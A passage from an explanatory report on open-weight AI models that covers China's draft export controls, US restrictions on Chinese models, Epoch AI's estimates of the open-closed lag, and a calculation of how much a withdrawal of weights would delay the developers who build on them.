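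The consultation closed on 15 November, but companies and their lawyers were still waiting for the final text in early December. On 20 November the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that registration was in force but the scope of both the technologies and the activities was unsettled. Yulchon, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, also expected the final scope to come after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treats the controls as a proposal, but it describes the consultation in the present tense, so its lawyers may have written it weeks earlier.

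Chinese developers kept introducing models in the meantime, but a new model does not always come with published weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, opened on 4 December, has 35 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the proposed limit, so the size and capability tests would cover it only if it ranked unusually high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a better test case. It was ninth on OpenRouter's usage list in early November, 經濟通 reported, and it also appears in the Arena rankings. But both sites offer closed models, so neither ranking shows that Moonshot published the weights.

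Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max appeared in November, a month after the draft, but the draft may not be the reason it was closed. Alibaba had also kept a flagship closed in the spring, when there was no draft, and it had the same commercial reasons in November. A clearer test would be a company that had always published its best model and stopped after 16 October. DeepSeek is the obvious one to watch, but if it holds back a model, the cause could be either the export rules or its own safety conditions, and the company will be able to cite whichever it prefers.

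### American limits on Chinese models

Washington cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a file. It can restrict trade with the laboratory, or it can restrict the followers.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which requires anyone who wants to send the company American technology to get a licence first. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but it does not stop American companies from downloading Zhipu's weights, because it restricts what is sent to Zhipu and not what Zhipu releases. Zhipu kept publishing, and in 2026 Harvey could still fine-tune Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A chip shortage might eventually slow Zhipu's releases, which would hurt followers, but the effect would take years to show and would be hard to trace to the listing.

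Limits on followers have mostly concerned DeepSeek's app. Texas banned it from state government devices at the end of January 2025, and other states and federal agencies followed, mainly because the app sends users' data to servers in China. Running the weights on American servers avoids this problem, and American companies took advantage of this immediately. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud service in the same week as the Texas ban. In February the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions that Beijing censors. The bans gave users a reason to switch from DeepSeek's own service to an American copy of its model, which probably increased DeepSeek's influence on American followers.

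No restriction that broad has been placed on the weights. Some in the Trump administration want blacklists or warnings, but in October 2026 the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times still described American sanctions on China's AI industry as a possibility. Two months earlier, Harvey had announced Tenet, a model built on a Chinese base, with plenty of publicity.

No Western government has barred its own companies from good weights that remain freely available elsewhere. Cursor did not name Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2 at launch, and Rakuten did not name the base of Rakuten AI 3.0. If they left out the names because they expected customers to dislike a Chinese base, an official warning could push some companies to other models without a ban. It could also lead others to say less about where their models come from, which would make the use of Chinese weights harder to measure without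 making it less common.

### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

If withdrawals slow open models down, the overall gap between open and closed models might widen. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. The way the lag works makes it impossible to establish whether Meta's absence and the spring closures caused the extra month.

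Call the date on which the first model of any kind reaches a score $s$ on some test $t_0(s)$, and the date on which developer $i$ publishes weights that reach the same score $t_i(s)$. The lag of open models at that score is

$$L(s) = \min_i t_i(s) - t_0(s)$$

The lag between closed and open models depends only on the fastest open developer. Suppose that three developers publish weights of a given quality four, five and nine months after a closed model reaches it. The lag is four months. If the slowest developer stops publishing, the lag stays at four months, although all of that developer's users have to find an alternative. If the fastest stops, the lag rises to five months, and if the fastest two stop, it rises to nine.

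Meta was no longer the fastest in 2025, so its departure could have left the lag unchanged. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3.6-Plus closed could have added anything from nothing to several months, depending on how soon another developer published something as good. The one-month change in the average is therefore weak evidence about the effect of either decision. It is also small for a measure that jumps whenever a strong model comes out and can move when a single release slips by a few weeks.

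Closed developers also affect the lag. If OpenAI and Anthropic speed up while the open laboratories keep their old pace, the lag grows even if nobody has withdrawn anything. Chip shortages in China can lengthen it, and training on the output of closed models can shorten it. All of these factors changed in 2026, along with the closures. Epoch's series cannot separate their effects because there is no group of open developers unaffected by the closures for comparison.

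The estimate gives roughly the age of the best base model that a company like Cursor can download, and leaves out what the company does with it. A four-month delay in the base model hurts a developer more if it adds only a few hundred training examples than if it does most of the training itself, as Cursor does.

The closures so far have been like the loss of one developer in the example. Each time, another laboratory was already ahead or a few weeks or months behind. A strictly enforced Chinese export rule would be closer to losing the first two or three developers on the same day, which has not happened in any of the cases since 2024.

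## Arguments over whether withdrawal would slow followers

In the cases since 2024, followers who lost one leader's weights could soon use another's. Predictions about the effect of a larger withdrawal have to rely on these milder cases. Most of the argument has taken place in the United States, first over Chinese followers of American models and more recently over American followers of Chinese ones.

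### Releases as a subsidy to rivals

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the first senators to challenge Meta over Llama, were concerned about misuse. In a 6 June letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), they asked how Meta had assessed the risks of LLaMA before its weights spread across the internet. They worried about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, and did not mention China or any other rival. They even wrote that open models could help keep a few companies from dominating the field. Their main complaint was that a company can update a closed model when people abuse it, while published weights stay available to "bad actors" permanently. This concern about misuse would apply even if no follower ever built anything better from the weights.

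In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief, called for rules on which chips, training data and code other countries may keep in their data centres, and wrote that some of the code might have to stay in the United States. Pablo Chavez, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a former Google policy executive, reads this as a plan to withhold technology from China. He also points out that OpenAI earns its money by selling access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them closed. A year later Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and other Democratic senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposing chip sales to China. They also objected to the Trump administration's support for American open-weight models and called restrictions on such models another way to stop Chinese advances, according to Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025).

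The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had already set out this reasoning in more detail in *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights. NTIA argued that a foreign developer that downloads an American model saves the time and money of building one. A company can spend the savings on better products or marketing, and a government that would have subsidised the training can spend them on education or other technologies. Developers can also learn from the model's design. Countries that cannot buy enough advanced chips gain the most, because American chips have already done the heaviest computing. On this view, each release partly undoes the export controls on chips.

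Followers save hardware when they keep the weights, as IDEA did with Ziya2, but not when they copy only the design. NTIA's evidence that rivals would need less hardware is weak because it concerns copied designs. NTIA cites the New York Times article about 01.AI, which treated a borrowed architecture as borrowed weights, and a CNAS comment that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train their own models.

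Building on open weights also saves only on training. A company that serves millions of customers needs many chips to run a model, whoever trained it, and NTIA's *Background* chapter notes that what a developer saves depends on how much it runs the model afterwards. Chip controls therefore still limit a follower with many users, but they hardly limit a military institute that wants a chatbot for a few hundred analysts.

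The best reply to the senators is that Chinese followers had alternatives by the time of the letter. Two months later, most newly uploaded fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese bases. Barring new American weights in 2025 would have taken away models that many followers were already leaving. The subsidy argument was stronger in 2023, when LLaMA had few rivals of similar quality, and it would become strong again if American developers regained a clear lead in open models.

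Closed models are also a partial substitute for open ones. NTIA observes that hackers linked to foreign governments had used ChatGPT even though open models were available. The example also supports the case for restriction, because OpenAI ran the servers and could cut the hackers off. OpenAI told NTIA that it could not have done so if they had been running published weights on their own machines.

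### Why the effect might be brief

EleutherAI, the CSET analyst William Hannas and Mark Zuckerberg have all doubted that keeping models closed would hold China back for long, but for different reasons.

EleutherAI argues that because the methods are public, releasing Llama 2's weights did not help other teams to build a competitor "for free any more than they already could". It was writing about one company, 01.AI, which had pretrained its own model, and it explicitly made no claim about the wider competition between the United States and China. Its reasoning does not extend to followers that reuse the released weights.

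Commenting on the ChatBIT story, Hannas asked whether anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar" and answered, "No, I don't see how you can." He said the best Chinese and American scientists work together too much for China to be shut out of new developments. Profit, a Pakistani business magazine that carried the Reuters story, adds that a 2023 CSET study found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. This is good evidence that China has people who know the methods, but much weaker evidence about whether any particular follower has the chips and money to use them.

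In a post of 23 July 2024 announcing Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". According to South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI*, his reason was that America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and could steal a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive. He argued that if all the leading models were closed, only a few large companies and those adversaries would have them. He wanted American companies to keep their lead by moving fast with an open ecosystem. Chavez again sees a commercial interest, since Meta builds AI into its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier such as OpenAI.

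Stealing a model helps followers less than a public release does. A government that steals a model may share it with a few trusted laboratories, but it has little reason to give it to a start-up or a university, and the thief gets no software updates or help from other users. Some stolen files do reach the public, as LLaMA's did, but a developer can guard a model much better if it never sends it to outside researchers. Chavez also notes that neither Altman nor Zuckerberg discussed China's own AI developers, some of whom were already publishing strong models. Within a year, most followers could download a better base model from Alibaba than from Meta.

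The strongest objection to all three is that a developer who knows how to train a model still needs the money to do it. According to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models*, when the agency asked how long open models take to match closed ones, EleutherAI itself answered that the main obstacle is funding, "which can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". 01.AI gave up pretraining because of the cost, although its engineers still knew how to train a model.

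In August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg extended his view to foreign open models, writing that he did not consider restricting access to them "an effective solution". He wants the government to remove hurdles for American open models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed four months earlier, so the company has not always followed his case for openness.

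### A change of supplier

Others expect followers to keep going after a withdrawal and simply build on somebody else's weights. For them the important question is whose.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value". It calls for America to have leading open models "founded on American values", but leaves each developer to decide whether to release one. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried that China was benefiting from American knowledge, but the plan backed open models anyway.

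By 2026 American companies had become followers too. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American start-ups and small technology companies, wrote to ask the administration not to cut off access to Chinese open weights. Its members include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the encrypted email company Proton. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appeal as the first time that Silicon Valley's small companies had organised against the industry's giants. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3 and would publish its weights five days later. On the day of the letter, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable.

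The association argued that American leadership needs both excellent American open models and continued access to the open models that the rest of the world can already use. It said a ban on downloads would not stop the models from spreading, because anyone can copy weights from one country to another for almost nothing. Foreign competitors would keep using them, it argued, while American companies paid more for less choice. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that the letter compares this to a tax on intelligence.

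The letter also contains five principles. One is that American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. Another would let federal agencies set stricter requirements for models controlled by companies from hostile countries, but only in government systems and critical infrastructure. Running or fine-tuning public weights on American servers would not by itself subject an American company to these requirements. The association wants the government to focus on things it can observe and enforce.

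Suhail Doshi, who founded one of the association's member companies, told Politico that a ban would make "hundreds of companies" shut down immediately and would be great for Anthropic, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. The association cites a survey in which almost half of the responding Y Combinator companies ran most of their operations on open weights. Nobody independent has checked the survey, and the reported result does not separate Chinese models from others. Companies that use American or European weights would survive a ban on Chinese ones, and the rest could switch to those or pay for a closed model. Some would fail if their prices depended on a cheap model, but Doshi opposes the ban, and his estimates of how many would close and how quickly are guesses.

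The claims that a ban would not stop Chinese weights and that it would destroy American companies can both be true, because a ban binds only companies that obey American law. A country that bars foreign weights therefore slows its own followers but may not slow those in other countries.

Larger companies and some politicians have made related arguments. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter in favour of open weights two days after the start-ups wrote. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". They also defend distillation (training one model on another's output) as a normal technique that the government should not confuse with theft.

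In a July 2026 U.S. Senate letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton wrote that he wanted customers around the world to build on American models so that the United States could set "standards, norms, and dependencies". He described Chinese open-weight models as dominant and cited another report's estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That estimate fits the association's survey only if many start-ups use Chinese models for minor tasks. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter on Adam Schiff's website said the administration's unpredictable approach to AI gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese weights. By that reasoning, even uncertainty about access to American closed models can change whose models companies build on.

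The best reply to this position is that a follower moving from Llama to Qwen may lose no time but still become dependent on decisions made in Beijing. Commenting on China's draft export controls in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. Others fear that Chinese models are unsafe to use. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, answers in Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. That addresses the fear that data will go to China, but a hidden flaw in the weights would still be present on an American server. It also does not help a follower whose supplier stops publishing.

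### NTIA's finding and the marginal effect

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the government to study open weights. The resulting report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the models and keep the option of restricting some of them later. NTIA wrote that how much American open models support AI development in hostile countries "is unknown".

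NTIA judged releases by their marginal effect, meaning the difference that a release makes compared with what people could do without it. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for a model with published weights than for a closed one;
- it is greater for these large, capable models than for smaller models or other technology such as a search engine;
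- it comes from a future release, over and above the weights that are already public.

The last condition matters most for followers. If a company's product scores 60 on some test with a leader's new base and would have scored 57 with the next-best base, the release added three points, even though the entire product runs on the leader's weights. Counts of derivative models therefore exaggerate a leader's effect. If Alibaba had never released Qwen, many of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would have been built on other models.

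If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish models of nearly equal quality, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost nothing, because followers could use the other two. Together, though, the three releases may save followers many months. The marginal effect of a release is therefore the right measure of whether one company's withdrawal would slow followers, but adding up the three marginal effects gives the wrong answer for a rule that stops all three. NTIA saw a similar problem with safety and warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another.

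In 2024, NTIA assumed that the best open models were American, and wrote that many of them were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Two years later, the largest open-weight model was Chinese. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published K3 on 27 July 2026, it also released tools for running the model efficiently and reliably. Alibaba and Huawei adapted computing systems with their own chips to run it. NTIA's hope that partner countries with access to American open models would use fewer Chinese ones also looks dated, now that Japanese and Singaporean developers build on Qwen and DeepSeek.

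Open models have become harder to anticipate too. NTIA wanted the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones, because a dangerous ability in a closed model would warn officials that open models could soon have it. In 2024, commenters told the agency that this lag was between about six months and a year and a half. Epoch AI has recently estimated it at three to four months. The 2024 figures came from interested parties who measured in different ways, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but officials probably have less time to react than NTIA expected.

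Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, and the 2025 plan directs NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. But the agency's central difficulty is still that researchers can study a model's effects properly only after its developer has released it, when it is too late to take the weights back.

### Calculating the delay

The disagreement becomes easier to follow with a rough calculation. A follower that loses an expected release can switch to the next-best released base or train its own. Let $g$ be the number of months by which the substitute trails the lost release, $r$ the extra months needed to redo post-training and adapt tools, and $t$ the months needed to train an equally good base. If the follower takes the faster route, its delay is

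$$d = \min(g + r,\ t)$$

Only the extra work belongs in $r$, because the follower would also have had to post-train the leader's new model.

Take an invented follower that needs nine months to train its own base. If another developer publishes models that are three months behind the lost one, and switching takes one month of rework, the delay is

$$d = \min(3 + 1,\ 9) = 4 \text{ months}$$

If nobody else publishes a usable base, the follower has to train its own and loses nine months.

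Nine months is also the longest that any withdrawal can delay this follower. Once the best substitute is more than eight months behind, the follower is faster training its own base, and further closures make no difference. A follower that cannot pretrain has no such limit on its delay, and without a substitute it never gets an equivalent base.

The parties differ mainly in the values they assume for $g$ and $t$. Withdrawal slows rivals a great deal only if both are large, so the senators must be assuming that they are. EleutherAI's point about public methods implies that $t$ is fairly small, at least for a company with money. The start-ups assume in their letter that $g$ is small for anyone allowed to use foreign weights and much larger for anyone who is not.

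Real cases give some idea of the values. After Alibaba and Z.ai kept some models closed in spring 2026, $g$ was a matter of weeks for followers who wanted a large base. The rework is short for a chatbot like ChatBIT because its developers could retrain it on the same 100,000 records. Harvey's rework would take longer, though it would have needed a new training run for any successor to K3 anyway.

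Thinking Machines built Inkling in less than nine months, but the result roughly matched Kimi K2.5, which was already public. If a follower's own base is weaker than the release it lost, $t$ has to include the time it takes to close that gap, so nine months is probably too short for most companies. However, the calculation leaves out the cheaper option of training the old base further, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. A follower that does this can make progress for a while without a new base.

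### When the loss recurs

The calculation covers one lost release. To see what happens over several years, suppose the leader would have published a better base every six months.

A follower that switches to a developer three months behind the old leader loses four months the first time, because it must also adapt its tools and data to the new model family. After that, each new base model arrives three months late. This delay does not grow, and it disappears if the new supplier catches up with the old leader, as Alibaba did with Meta.

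A follower that trains its own base model loses nine months the first time but gains a team, a dataset and working software. If it can then produce a new base every six months, it stays nine months behind where it would have been. A follower that can neither switch to another open model nor pretrain its own loses another six months with each release the leading developer withholds, so its slowdown is permanent.

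Followers that learn to pretrain could still be set back more than once, because the cost keeps rising. NTIA cites a CNAS estimate that the cost of training the leading models doubles about every ten months, which would make it roughly twelve times higher after three years. A follower that only aims to match last year's models pays much less than the leader, since better methods and chips lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability. But a company that learned to pretrain in 2023 could still be unable to afford it two years later.

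New followers also lack the skills of older ones. If Cursor learns to pretrain and keeps its weights private, a start-up founded next year will face the same delay of nine months or more, unless it can hire Cursor's engineers. Each generation of companies then loses that time again, even though each company that can afford to learn loses it only once. The outcome is different if a company that learns to pretrain publishes its weights, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, which it built using Chinese work. Other developers can now start from Inkling. After a general withdrawal, a single capable follower that did the same would give all the others a substitute, and their delay would shrink to the gap between its model and the one they had lost.
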